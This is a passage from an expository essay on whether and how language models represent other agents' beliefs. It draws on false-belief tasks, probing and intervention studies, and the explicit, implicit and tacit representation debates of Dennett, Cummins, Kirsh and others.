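# Explicit, implicit and tacit representation of other agents' beliefs in neural networks

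## Where in a network could someone else's belief be?

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to agents and to use them to predict what those agents will do. Psychologists have studied it in apes since the late 1970s and in children since the early 1980s. More recently, they and computer scientists have looked for it in large language models, neural networks that produce text by predicting one word (or piece of a word) after another. A simple test uses two sentences: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with *blue*, and "In fact the cup is" with *red*. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), who use this example in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that every model they tested kept the two colours apart. When completing the sentence about Anna's belief,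 the models gave her colour in 82 to 100 percent of cases and the true colour instead in at most 3 percent.

A network that answers questions about what Anna thinks might have a distinct internal state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue", which later parts of the network use to produce the answer. It might instead keep only the information needed to work out Anna's view, and do so when a question calls for it. Or it might never have such a state, and training might only have disposed it to answer as if it did. The words *explicit*, *implicit* and *tacit* mark roughly these differences, in a usage that owes much to Daniel Dennett's three styles of representation. The distinction matters because, on one influential view, attributing a belief requires representing it. If that view is right, a network with only the disposition seems to answer every question about Anna correctly without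 attributing any belief to her.

### The false-belief task

Anna's cup is a simple version of the false-belief task, which tests what an agent thinks or will do when the agent's belief differs from the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the task in 1983 with a story about a boy, Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The child following the story then has to say where Maxi will look. Maxi's belief must be false because, if the chocolate had stayed put, a child could ignore Maxi and pass by naming its location. In their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, Wimmer and Perner claim that understanding someone's wrong belief "requires explicit representation" of the wrongness. This is a claim about what goes on inside the child, which the child's answers alone could not establish.

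Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted the puppet play for a study of autistic children, and their characters, Sally and Anne, have since become standard. Younger children name the place where the object really is, while older children name the place where its owner left it. According to *Theory of Mind* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this change typically happens in the preschool years worldwide.

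Language models have since taken the same test. To prevent models from relying on memorised answers, Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new stories. GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-old children, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman responded by making small changes to stories of this kind. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it holds chocolate. When the bag is made transparent, the character can see the popcorn, but models of the time still attributed the false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* attributes many of the errors to a poor grasp of the world, since the models had only read about transparent bags and had never seen through one. The errors therefore do not show that the models failed to represent beliefs.

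Correct answers are also hard to interpret. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue that people who disagree about whether language models have theory of mind are often asking different questions. Some ask whether the models' answers match people's, and others ask whether the computations behind the answers do. The paper imagines a robot whose only instruction is to move its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. With a dot on its forehead and a mirror in front of it, the robot would pass the usual test of self-recognition without recognising itself.

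A language model could also pass the Anna test with a simple trick, such as repeating whichever colour came first. Steele and colleagues shuffled the order of the clauses and put two colours into the stories to block such tricks, and one of their controls suggests how much a trick can raise a score. On harder questions, about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 94 percent right when the story mentioned a single colour and 28 percent when it mentioned two.

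Better tests reduce the number of possible explanations. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) adopts two criteria from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The task must require the test-taker to distinguish the agent's mental state from its own knowledge, and it must rule out lower-level processes such as keyword matching. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. They then compared mathematical models of a player to find which best reproduced the choices in one of the games. The simplest player only learns which moves succeed, a more sophisticated one predicts the opponent from past moves, and the most sophisticated also anticipates how its own moves will influence the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5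 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and outperformed the human participants. This is good evidence that GPT-5 behaves as a player that models its opponent would, but it is still an inference from choices, and Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that identical choices need not come from the same process.

### What it takes to attribute a belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a representational approach on which a person who believes something typically has a representation with the same content in their head. Philosophers commonly add that beliefs help cause what people do, and most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. It is about having beliefs, but it extends easily to attributing them, which is what the question about Anna concerns. Applied to attribution, representationalism is the view that a system attributes a belief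 only if it has an inner state with that attribution as its content, and that state helps cause what the system does. A state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue" would not be enough if it made no difference to any answer, and neither would a correct answer with no such state behind it. Whether the model itself believes anything is a further question, which one can leave open, as Steele and colleagues do.

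The rival position, dispositionalism, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the fitting ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its appeal with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Dennett's version starts from the "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. If the ascription captures a real pattern in the behaviour, the system has the belief, and Dennett accepts that a good enough chess program would then have beliefs too. By the same standard, a model attributes a belief to Anna if its answers keep fitting that description across many different questions, such as what colour she would name or whether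 the sight of the cup would surprise her. The robot with the red dot is less of a problem for this view than it seems, because it would fail as soon as the test changed. The two camps would disagree about a system that never failed.

### Inside a transformer

Settling that dispute for a language model requires some idea of where in the network a state could be. The models at issue are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign each token a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads them and adds something to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and one layer can add information to it for a later layer to use. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, and in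 Anna's case *blue* gets a higher probability than *red*.

Information moves between tokens through attention. At each position, the network compares the current vector with those at earlier positions and brings in a weighted mixture of what they hold. In a model that generates text, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. A later question therefore can't affect the state at the word "blue" in Anna's sentence, but the state at the last word of the question can draw on the whole story.

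Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. Activations are the temporary values that the network computes from a particular input, and they make up the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the model's input text to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge, which only further training can change.

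Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the physical state that represents something, from its content, which is what it represents. A pattern of activations could be a vehicle with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue". Recovering the content from the vehicle requires a decoder, which may be a later part of the network or a researcher's instrument.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some content from a network's activations. In Anna's case they would run the model on many stories, record the residual stream at some position, and train the probe to separate the stories in which she thinks *blue* from those in which she thinks *red*. Success shows that the activations carry information about her belief. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this the first of four conditions that together suffice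 for representation, and defines it as mutual information. With R for the state and z for what Anna thinks:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If Anna thinks *blue* in half of the stories and *red* in the other half, H(z) is one bit. If the state R determines z, then H(z | R) is zero and R carries the whole bit.

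A probe can recover the full bit of information about Anna's belief even if the network doesn't represent that belief. The probe may have picked up something that correlates with her belief in those stories, such as which colour word came first. A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, which is why researchers prefer small linear ones. The network may also not use the information the probe extracts. A failed probe is inconclusive too, because a different one might have succeeded.

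Yetman's remaining conditions therefore concern use. The system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Researchers test for this by intervention, changing an internal state while the network runs to see whether the output changes as it should if the state has the supposed content. Steele and colleagues describe a small example in which the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue. The experimenters run the model on a second story in which the colour is red, then copy one small part of the internal state from that run into the first at the moment of answering, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changes from *blue* to *red*.

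When a representation is altered, the output should change to match, not just get worse. Yetman gives the example of Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves alone. When Neel Nanda and colleagues flipped a piece in the board state their probe had found, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of transformers that track interacting agents, also treats its successful readings of each agent's beliefs as merely correlational, and then intervenes on the representations.

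Interventions also have limits. If either of two states is enough to produce an answer, changing only one may have no effect. A single vehicle may also have several contents, so that a change meant for one disturbs the others. For theory of mind, evidence from interventions is still limited. Van Duijn and colleagues describe behavioural results as extensive, but work with probes and interventions as sparse.

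### Attribution, belief mark and attribution rule

Researchers also need to specify what they are searching for, because "the model represents Anna's belief" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes the standard account of mindreading, on which a mindreader must at least represent attitudes such as belief, represent their contents, and appreciate how attitudes are related. In the example of Anna's cup, this suggests three things to search for.

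The attribution is the particular claim that Anna thinks the cup is blue. It is specific to this story, and its variable part is the colour. The belief mark is whatever identifies *blue* as Anna's view rather than the fact. Both colours occur in the story, so a network that represented *blue* and *red* without this mark could answer correctly only by luck. The attribution rule is the general principle that produces attributions across cases. The network has little need of it when the text states what Anna believes. But if Anna watches Ben paint the cup blue and leaves before he repaints it red, no sentence mentions her belief, and the network has to use something like "people believe what they have seen" to arrive at *blue*.

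We can tell these apart by the errors a model makes without them. A model that lost the colour might answer *green*. Without the mark, it would say that Anna believes the true colour, or report the colour she believes as the true one. A model that lacked only the rule would do badly only when it had to infer a belief that the text didn't state. Steele and colleagues find the colour and the selection between belief and reality in separate places in the network.

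So each may take a different form. *Blue* might be in a readable state, while the mark consists in how the question directs attention and the rule has no state of its own. Of the three, the rule is the most likely to lack a state, because a system can conform to a rule without representing it. Yetman's example is a driver, Maha, who has to reach her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may consult a map, or she may turn right at every corner out of habit, in a town where right turns happen to lead to the school. In the second case, she conforms to a rule that she doesn't represent as the way there. This is not obviously incompatible with representationalism about attribution, which requires a state with the attribution as its content but not a state that represents the rule.

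A network's weights are fixed before it reads a new story, so they cannot store a belief that first comes up in that story. If the network stores Anna's view of the cup at all, it does so in activations. Otherwise, it must derive that view from its weights and activations together when the question arrives. The weights can supply only what stays the same from one story to the next, such as the attribution rule and the means of telling a character's view from the facts. Famous stories are a partial exception, because training texts repeat the Sally and Anne story so often that the weights may already store the answer.

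## Dennett's three styles of representation

Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1983), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He wanted to know how computers represent things, as a guide to how minds might. Programmers mostly deal with explicit representations, and Spitzer (2016) suggests in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* that this may be why cognitive scientists looked for similar structures in the head. Dennett thought they had paid too little attention to knowledge built into the way a machine works.

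### The definitions

By Dennett's definition, which O'Brien and Opie (1997) quote in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, a system represents information explicitly only if it contains a physically structured object, such as a formula or a string of symbols, in the "functionally relevant place". The symbols must have an interpretation, and the system must have some mechanism for reading the object. Suppose a file on a computer's disk contains the sentence "Anna thinks the cup is blue", but the program that answers questions about Anna never opens the file. The sentence is physically there and has a clear meaning, but it isn't explicit for that program.

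A representation can be explicit in this sense without being conscious. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) distinguishes how a system stores content from how a person knows it. The visual system, for example, processes a great deal that nobody becomes aware of, and much of it may still be explicit. An explicit representation also doesn't have to look like a sentence. O'Brien and Opie apply the definition to neural networks and count a stable pattern of activation as explicit, because it is a distinct physical state and its effects elsewhere in the network depend on its precise profile. If they are right, a pattern in a transformer's residual stream could explicitly represent what Anna thinks.

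A system implicitly represents whatever its explicit representations logically imply. In Spitzer's example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up. Anna's belief could be implicit in the same way. A system might store "Anna last saw the cup when it was blue" and "Everyone believes that a thing still has the colour they last saw on it". Together these imply that Anna believes the cup is blue, whether or not the system ever draws that conclusion.

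Dennett illustrates tacit representation by asking how a pocket calculator represents the truths of arithmetic. The calculator explicitly represents each problem, its answer and various interim results, but it contains no rules of arithmetic to look up.

A simple adding circuit shows how this is possible. It works on binary numbers, in which 10 stands for two. Each column of digits has its own circuit, which receives the two digits in that column and any carry from the column to its right. It produces a 1 if an odd number of these inputs are 1, and sends a carry to the left if at least two are. When the circuit adds two and two (10 + 10), the right-hand column receives two 0s and produces 0. The middle column receives two 1s, produces 0 and sends a carry. The left-hand column receives only the carry and produces 1, so the result is 100, binary for four. The carry is explicit, since the next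 column reads it. But no part of the circuit stores "2 + 2 = 4" or the rule for carrying, and nothing it does store implies them. The circuit adds correctly because engineers arranged its parts to conform to arithmetic.

Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that works by lookup table. It would store each sum with its answer and find the right entry, so its sums would be explicit. For whole numbers from 0 to 99 it would need 10,000 entries, one for each ordered pair. Within that range the two calculators would give the same answers, but they would fail differently when damaged. Deleting one entry from the table would spoil one sum, while breaking the carry in one column of the circuit would spoil every sum that needed it. Similarly, a correct answer about Anna doesn't show which kind of representation a network used to produce it, but intervening on the network can help to show this.

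### Why some competence has to be tacit

The lookup-table calculator takes the two numbers, finds the matching entry and displays the answer, none of which its table describes. The designers could store instructions for these steps too, but the machine would then have to carry out those instructions.

Lewis Carroll turned this problem into a dialogue in 1895. A tortoise grants Achilles two premises but refuses to accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the other two. Achilles does so, and the tortoise asks for a fourth premise, stating that the conclusion follows from the first three. However many premises Achilles adds, none of them can draw the conclusion for the tortoise. Dennett took his own version from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who concluded, in a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert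 Ryle* calls memorable, that knowing-how is logically prior to knowing-that. For a machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. A stored rule has no effect until something applies it.
2. Whatever applies the rule either consults a further stored rule about how to do so, or applies it simply because of how it works.
3. If applying a rule always meant consulting a further one, the system would have to consult infinitely many rules before it did anything.
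4. No finite system can do that, and yet finite systems act.
5. So a system that acts on stored rules must, at some point, apply one simply because of how it works.

Programmers know the first premise from practice. As Cummins (1986) remarks in *Inexplicit Information*, putting a rule in a computer's memory does not make the computer execute it. Even Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of explicit mental representation, accepts the conclusion. According to Steiner, Fodor holds that rules may be explicit, but that the chain of rules has to end in hardwired processes.

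The argument therefore proves that any system that acts on rules must have some tacit competence. It doesn't show which competence is tacit, and there may be very little of it. A general-purpose computer can keep an entire arithmetic program in memory, as long as its circuits can fetch and carry out a few basic kinds of instruction. We know that a pocket calculator adds tacitly from how engineers build it, not from the regress argument. Similarly, a language model must have some tacit competence, but it might still store the rule "people believe what they have seen" and consult it. The argument gives even less reason to think that a particular attribution, such as "Anna thinks the cup is blue", is tacit, because storing a claim about one person and one cup starts no regress.

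### The chess program and its queen

In an earlier essay, "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett recalls a programmer's criticism of a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because it told opponents that they could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

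Fodor replied in 1985, in a passage that McDermott (2014) discusses in *The Logic of Qualia*. He conceded that the rule about the queen might emerge from simpler rules of thumb, some of which might not be explicit either. But he insisted that the program must explicitly represent both the actual board position and the positions it is considering. On the representational theory of chess playing, a train of thought about chess is a causal sequence of representations of chess positions. If a player could think about a game without any such representations, the theory would be false.

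By analogy, a network would have to represent Anna's changing belief explicitly, like the board, while the unchanging attribution rule could be built in. But Fodor's claim is that the board must be explicit if the representational theory is true, and Dennett's example was meant to challenge theories of that kind.

Cummins first sets aside an easy explanation of how a chess program could come to behave this way. The program might contain a rule that makes it adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of moving its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running system will construct the explicit goal of deploying the queen. That goal counts as explicit even though it isn't in the written program, because what matters is which representations exist while the system runs.

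Cummins describes several ways in which the running chess system could contain information about the queen without ever constructing such a goal. One of them depends on the order in which a program does things. In his example, a program that finds faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Once it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, because it could not have got there otherwise. Cummins calls this information control-implicit, and the system doesn't need to record it anywhere. In chess, a program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. If it also favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find early in the game, it will reach the queen much sooner than its designers expected.

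The fault-finder is a problem for the division between a changing board and fixed rules, because whether the power supply works varies from one appliance to the next, and the program keeps track of this without representing it explicitly. The computer does explicitly record which instruction comes next, as Fodor could reply, but it uses that record as the address of an instruction, and no part of the system uses it as information about the power supply. Dennett allows for temporary tacit representations, such as those of a lift that switches between a workday program and one for nights and weekends. A model might likewise enter a temporary condition in which it answers *blue* to questions about Anna, without any state that a later layer uses as a representation of what she thinks. The comparison is loose, because a standard transformer runs through its layers in the same order whatever the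 input. Its closest equivalent to control flow is attention, which brings different information to each position depending on the input.

Information can also depend on the environment, in which case Cummins calls it domain-implicit. He imagines giving someone directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions never state where he lives, but anyone they led to the bus depot could rightly complain that they were wrong. The address isn't implicit in Dennett's sense either, because it doesn't follow from the directions and the starting point. A reader would have to walk the route or trace it on a detailed map to find the house. A chess program's tactics for controlling the centre could work like this. If good opponents tend to respond to those tactics in the same way, and their replies leave the queen as the only piece that can protect the knights,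 the queen will come out early, and the goal of drawing it out will belong to the opponents.

A model that passes the Anna test by repeating whichever colour came first relies on information of this kind, because the link between that colour and Anna's belief comes from how the stories were written. Shuffling the clauses would break that link, much as moving the station wagon would in the earlier example.

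Finally, a system can execute a rule without representing it. Imagine the chess program contains the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". When the program runs on an ordinary computer, another program, the interpreter, reads the instruction and carries it out. The instruction is explicit for the interpreter, but the chess system only executes it. If engineers built the same program into a chip, no part of the machine would read the instruction. Cummins says the chess system represents its rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "If pulled, then stretch". He denies that the system believes the rule, since it can neither reason from it nor test it against evidence.

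He contrasts this with two systems for repairing appliances. One stores the rule "If the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". The other stores the belief that an appliance won't start unless someone has plugged it in, and must infer from this that it should check the plug. Both check the plug, but the second is slower and makes different kinds of mistake. Cummins concludes that the two systems hold different knowledge, and rejects the usual view that they hold the same knowledge in different forms.

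Cummins's executed rule closely resembles Dennett's calculator, but Cummins is more cautious. He accepts that the system contains information about the queen and that this information helps to explain its play. However, he denies that the system represents the information, whereas Dennett would say that it does so tacitly.

### Implied content and derivable content

Dennett counts information as implicitly represented if it follows logically from what is stored explicitly. This definition is simple, but it leaves out the system that is supposed to do the representing. Logicians write S ⊨ p when a set of sentences S implies a sentence p. We can write S ⊢M p when a machine M can produce p from S by its own procedures. Dennett's definition uses the first relation, but the machine's behaviour depends on the second, and neither guarantees the other.

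A machine can't always derive what its stored content implies. A system might store both sentences about donkeys and have no procedure for combining them. Even a system built for logic can fail. The programming language Prolog answers questions by trying its stored rules and facts in order. Suppose its first rule is that X is a neighbour of Y if Y is a neighbour of X, followed by the fact that Anna is Ben's neighbour. Asked whether Ben is Anna's neighbour, Prolog applies the rule and checks whether Anna is Ben's. It applies the same rule to that question, and keeps swapping the names without ever reaching the fact that would answer it.

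Logical implication also counts far too much as implicitly represented, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. A network that read about Anna's cup might store "the cup is blue", "the cup is red" and "nothing is both", without marking *blue* as only Anna's opinion. By Dennett's definition, it would then implicitly represent that the cup is green and that Eeyore has no ears.

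A machine can also derive things that its stored sentences don't imply. A Prolog program can pass an addition to the computer's arithmetic circuits and get the right answer, though it stores no sentences about numbers from which the answer follows. A network could derive another agent's beliefs in a similar way. "Anna watched Ben paint the cup blue and then left" does not logically imply that she thinks the cup is blue, because she might have forgotten, or guessed that he would repaint it. The conclusion follows only with a principle about what people believe. If that principle is built into the network but not stored, Anna's belief is not implicit in Dennett's sense, even if the network could derive it at once. It isn't explicit either, because the network has not yet derived it. "Tacit" also fits poorly, since the built-in machinery embodies a general principle and has no particular connection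 with Anna.

So one of the most likely arrangements in a language model falls between Dennett's definitions. "Derivable content" is a better name for it, and other philosophers have moved in the same direction. O'Brien and Opie count information as inexplicit when a system could make it explicit but hasn't yet, and they don't require that it follow by logic. Chandler, in *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), uses Dennett's own term "potentially explicit" for content that a system can derive, and doubts that merely implied content explains anything. In an example of Dennett's, four men have learned different things about a murder in Trafalgar Square. What each man knows implies the same further proposition, and all four behave alike when asked whether it is true. Chandler points out that they do so because each can derive the proposition when asked. If one of them couldn't, the implication would not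 help us predict his answer.

Some conclusions can be derived in a single step, while others take a long calculation. David Kirsh measured explicitness by the amount of work needed to derive the content.

### Is tacit representation really representation?

Dennett admitted that he had given only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition" of "tacit", pointing to examples and leaving readers to see what they had in common. The examples can be read in two ways. Saying that a calculator tacitly represents arithmetic could mean that its circuitry represents how to add. Or it could mean only that the calculator is disposed to give answers that agree with arithmetic, in which case calling this representation adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

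On the weaker reading, far too many things count as representing a rule. Chandler gives the example of the planets, which move in agreement with Kepler's laws but presumably don't represent them. It is also unclear which rule a system tacitly represents. An eight-digit calculator agrees with arithmetic only while the total fits on the display, so strictly speaking its behaviour fits a more complicated rule that includes this limit. Chandler also discusses a network trained on examples of Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. Because its training examples are limited, the network may follow the law only roughly. One could say that it represents either the law or the slightly different rule that describes its outputs.

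Chandler answers both worries by appealing to function. The network's function is to produce outputs that agree with Ohm's law, so it counts as representing that law even when it makes errors. The planets have no function, so they represent no laws.

Spitzer uses the idea of function to defend more fully the view that tacit states are real representations. She starts from Fred Dretske's account, on which a state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire because fires reliably cause it, but carrying that information is not its function, so it does not represent fire. Functions can come from design, learning or natural selection. Spitzer argues that the calculator's circuitry meets both conditions, because it contains information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed it to contain that information.

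Spitzer's other main example is a female cricket, which finds a mate by his song. Her body is built to transmit sounds at the frequency of her species' song, and each burst of song makes her turn and walk a short way towards it. Repeated bursts bring her to the male without any map, though the task might seem to require her to recognise the song, locate its source and plan a route. Spitzer says that the cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, with natural selection in the place of the engineers.

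The condition about information is the weaker part of the defence. For Dretske, a state carries information about something by varying with it, as smoke varies with fire. Spitzer sets that explanation aside here and relies on an everyday sense of information, in which a swimmer who can do a flip-turn has information about how to do one. The difference matters because a finished circuit doesn't vary. By the measure that Yetman uses, a state that is always the same carries zero bits about anything, since observing it can't reduce uncertainty.

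One can repair the argument by looking at how the circuit came about. If the engineers had wanted a machine that multiplied, they would have built a different circuit. The circuitry therefore varies with the operation across the machines they might have built, and so carries information about which operation they chose. The same applies to a trained network. If people in the training texts regularly believed things they had no way of knowing, training would have produced different weights. Dretske also counts learning as a source of function, but training adjusted the weights to predict text, so someone would still have to show that they have the function of carrying information about belief.

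The repaired argument distinguishes the calculator from the planets, but it may exclude the chess program that made the topic famous. If the programmers never intended the queen to come out early, nothing in the program has the function of bringing that about. Chandler treats the case as a tacit desire, on the grounds that the program is designed to get the queen out. That would fit a program whose designers wanted an early queen, but not the accidental cases Cummins describes, where the programmer's remark predicts the play just as well.

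Spitzer's conclusion is also limited to know-how, which she holds is what tacit representations carry, while facts are represented explicitly or implicitly. A circuit that represents how to add need not represent that two and two make four. Similarly, weights that represented how to work out what people believe would not by themselves represent that Anna thinks the cup is blue. A representationalist who demands a state with that content could accept all of Spitzer's defence and still ask where in the network the state is.

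## Kirsh's measure: how much work it takes to extract the information

A researcher looking for a state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue" has to know what would count as finding one. Dennett's definition requires a physical object that some mechanism can read, but it sets no limit on how hard the reading may be. In "When Is Information Explicitly Represented?" (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that explicitness depends mainly on how quickly a system can get at information and use it.

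### The model of the printed word

Kirsh thought that we take our idea of explicitness from words on a page. Steiner lists four properties that Kirsh finds in printed words. They have a visible location, they keep their meaning when moved to another sentence, their meaning is definite, and anyone who knows the language has direct access to it without translating or interpreting. Kirsh doubted that we should expect mental representations to have all four. Location is already a problem in a transformer, where the representations of Anna's colour and the true colour may each involve every number in the same vector.

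Readers can't always get the meaning of a printed sentence directly either. One of Kirsh's examples is the grammatical English sentence "Police police police police police", which means that police whom other police supervise also supervise police. Most people have to work this out, even though every word is familiar and visible.

Kirsh therefore replaced the four properties of words with four conditions on how a system handles its symbols:

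1. The system can easily separate one symbol from another.
2. It is trivial to identify which symbol it is and what it means.
3. The system can read the symbol in constant time, and the symbol fits within its span of attention.
4. The information that the symbol explicitly carries depends on which processes it activates in constant time.

In computer science, a task takes "constant time" if it takes no longer as the amount of material grows. A program that stores a million sentences about people's beliefs in no particular order may have to search them all to find what Anna thinks about the cup, and a longer list would take longer. If an index leads straight from "Anna" and "cup" to the right sentence, the program needs only a few steps however long the list is. The program stores the sentence and can read it in both cases, so they are the same under Dennett's definition, but the indexed version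 fits Kirsh's third condition better.

Kirsh's fourth condition concerns which information a symbol carries explicitly. Most people who see the numeral 3125 know at once that it stands for an odd number greater than three thousand, but very few recognize it at once as five to the fifth power. By this condition, the numeral explicitly carries the first piece of information for most readers, but not the second.

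### From a threshold to a scale

Kirsh also proposed a graded measure of explicitness. The less computation a creature C must do to extract information I from a representation R, the more explicitly R carries I for C. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" both pick out the number five, but the phrase is less explicit because the reader has to calculate the root. The phrase "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also picks out five, but it is even less explicit because the root takes more work to calculate.

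The amount of work depends on the reader. For someone who has memorised the powers of five up to the seventeenth, even the longest of these expressions takes only a moment's recall. A creature with a powerful visual system may quickly extract information from a picture that it would extract only slowly from a description. Practice can also reduce the work, as when an experienced taster recognises a wine at once.

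Kirsh's measure ranks derivable content by how much work it takes to extract. If a system stores "Anna last saw the cup when it was blue", it may need only one step to work out that she thinks it is blue. Working out what Anna thinks Ben thinks will usually take more. The measure excludes content that follows logically from what the system stores but that none of its procedures can produce. A network that stored a contradiction about the cup would therefore implicitly represent only what it could derive, whereas by Dennett's definition it would implicitly represent every sentence.

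### Ease, presence and variety of use

Robert Hadley replied to Kirsh in 1995 that the constant-time test is far too strict, because almost no natural-language sentence would pass it. Longer sentences take longer to understand, and English sentences can be any length. Hadley also rejected Kirsh's claim that our ordinary use of "explicit" is seriously confused, and offered definitions closer to that use.

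The objection about sentences is weaker against the graded measure, which has no threshold that a sentence must meet. "Anna thinks the cup is blue" takes little work to understand, and the sentence about the police takes more. But ordinary usage supports Hadley. A contract that states a penalty on page 90 states it explicitly, even if the page is hard to find. Kirsh could answer that the penalty is explicit for someone looking at page 90 and much less so for someone who has just picked up the contract. That distinction is useful, but it differs from what lawyers mean by "explicit".

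Steiner objects that the measure describes how easily a system can use information, when the original question was whether the system contains a state with that content. Steiner argues that the measure would therefore count information in a specialised part of the visual system as inexplicit if the rest of the mind could not use it, even if it affected behaviour. Steiner adds that the measure fails to distinguish information that a system could easily use from information that it is using now. A network's weights contain a lot of information unrelated to Anna's cup, and whatever the network could quickly retrieve from them would count as explicit even when the network was not using it.

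The visual example is a problem only if the information has to be easy for the whole creature to extract. The next stage of visual processing may extract it very easily. To deal with the other consequence, one can apply the measure only to states that the system has produced for the current case, which in a transformer are its activations. This concedes something to Steiner, because it requires the representation to be present, which ease of access doesn't guarantee. Kirsh might accept this requirement, since as Steiner reads him, he still seems to require that a representation be physically distinct.

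Steiner proposes instead that a system explicitly represents some content at a given moment if it then contains a distinct physical structure whose function is to carry that content. The structure may share some of its neurons with others, but if exactly the same active neurons carry two contents at the same time, Steiner counts neither as explicit. Taken literally, this is too strict for a transformer, because two colours can each involve every number in a vector and still be easy to recover with different weighted sums of those numbers. Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, look for a compromise, with conditions that keep a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree.

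Andy Clark's view was closer to Kirsh's. In *The Presence of a Symbol* (1992), he argued that we cannot separate an inner code from the processes that use it. He also thought that Kirsh's scale, which measures how easily a system can use information, needed a second dimension for how many different ways the system can use it.

Suppose a network has a state from which it can easily produce the word "blue" after "Anna thinks the cup is". If that state had no effect on whether the network predicts that Anna will be surprised by a red cup, it would score well on ease and badly on variety. The text of the story scores well on variety, since it bears on almost any question about Anna, but badly on ease, since each answer takes work. Clark's second dimension, variety, also suggests testing a state by changing it from *blue* to *red*. If the state serves many uses, the network's answers should change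 together across all of them.

### A network that always takes the same number of steps

The constant-time test counts too much as explicit in a transformer, whereas Hadley found that it counts too little as explicit in sentences. A model with 32 layers takes 32 successive steps to produce its next token, whether the question is about Anna's belief or the fifth root of 3125. A longer prompt requires more comparisons between tokens, but the network can make them in parallel, so the number of successive steps stays the same. If we apply the test loosely, everything the model can answer in a single pass through its layers is explicit from the start, when the network has only looked up a vector for each token. The test would exclude only answers that require the model to write out some working first.

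To make the measure useful again, we can apply it layer by layer and ask how complex a reader must be to extract the content from the residual stream at each point. A linear reader multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and bases its answer on the total. A more complex reader has a hidden layer, a set of intermediate units that transform such totals before combining them. The most complex reader we need to consider is the rest of the network. If a linear reader can extract Anna's colour after layer 20, but only a much more complex one can after layer 5, her colour has become more explicit between those layers.

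The number of remaining layers also matters, because only those layers can still extract the information. After layer 30 of 32, the network cannot use content that would take four more layers to extract, though a researcher's four-layer probe could still find it. Moving to the next token doesn't remove this limit, because each layer at a later position can draw only on what the layers below it produced at earlier positions. To run the content through all its layers again, the model has to express it in generated text and process that text as input.

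### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information, the quantity in Yetman's first condition for representation, can't register any of this work. If g is any function that the network applies to a state R, and z is what Anna thinks, then

I(g(R), z) ≤ I(R, z)

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about Anna's belief but can't add any, and if the processing is reversible, it loses none. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to probes. It studies BERT, a transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for different words or contexts. Under that assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence itself.

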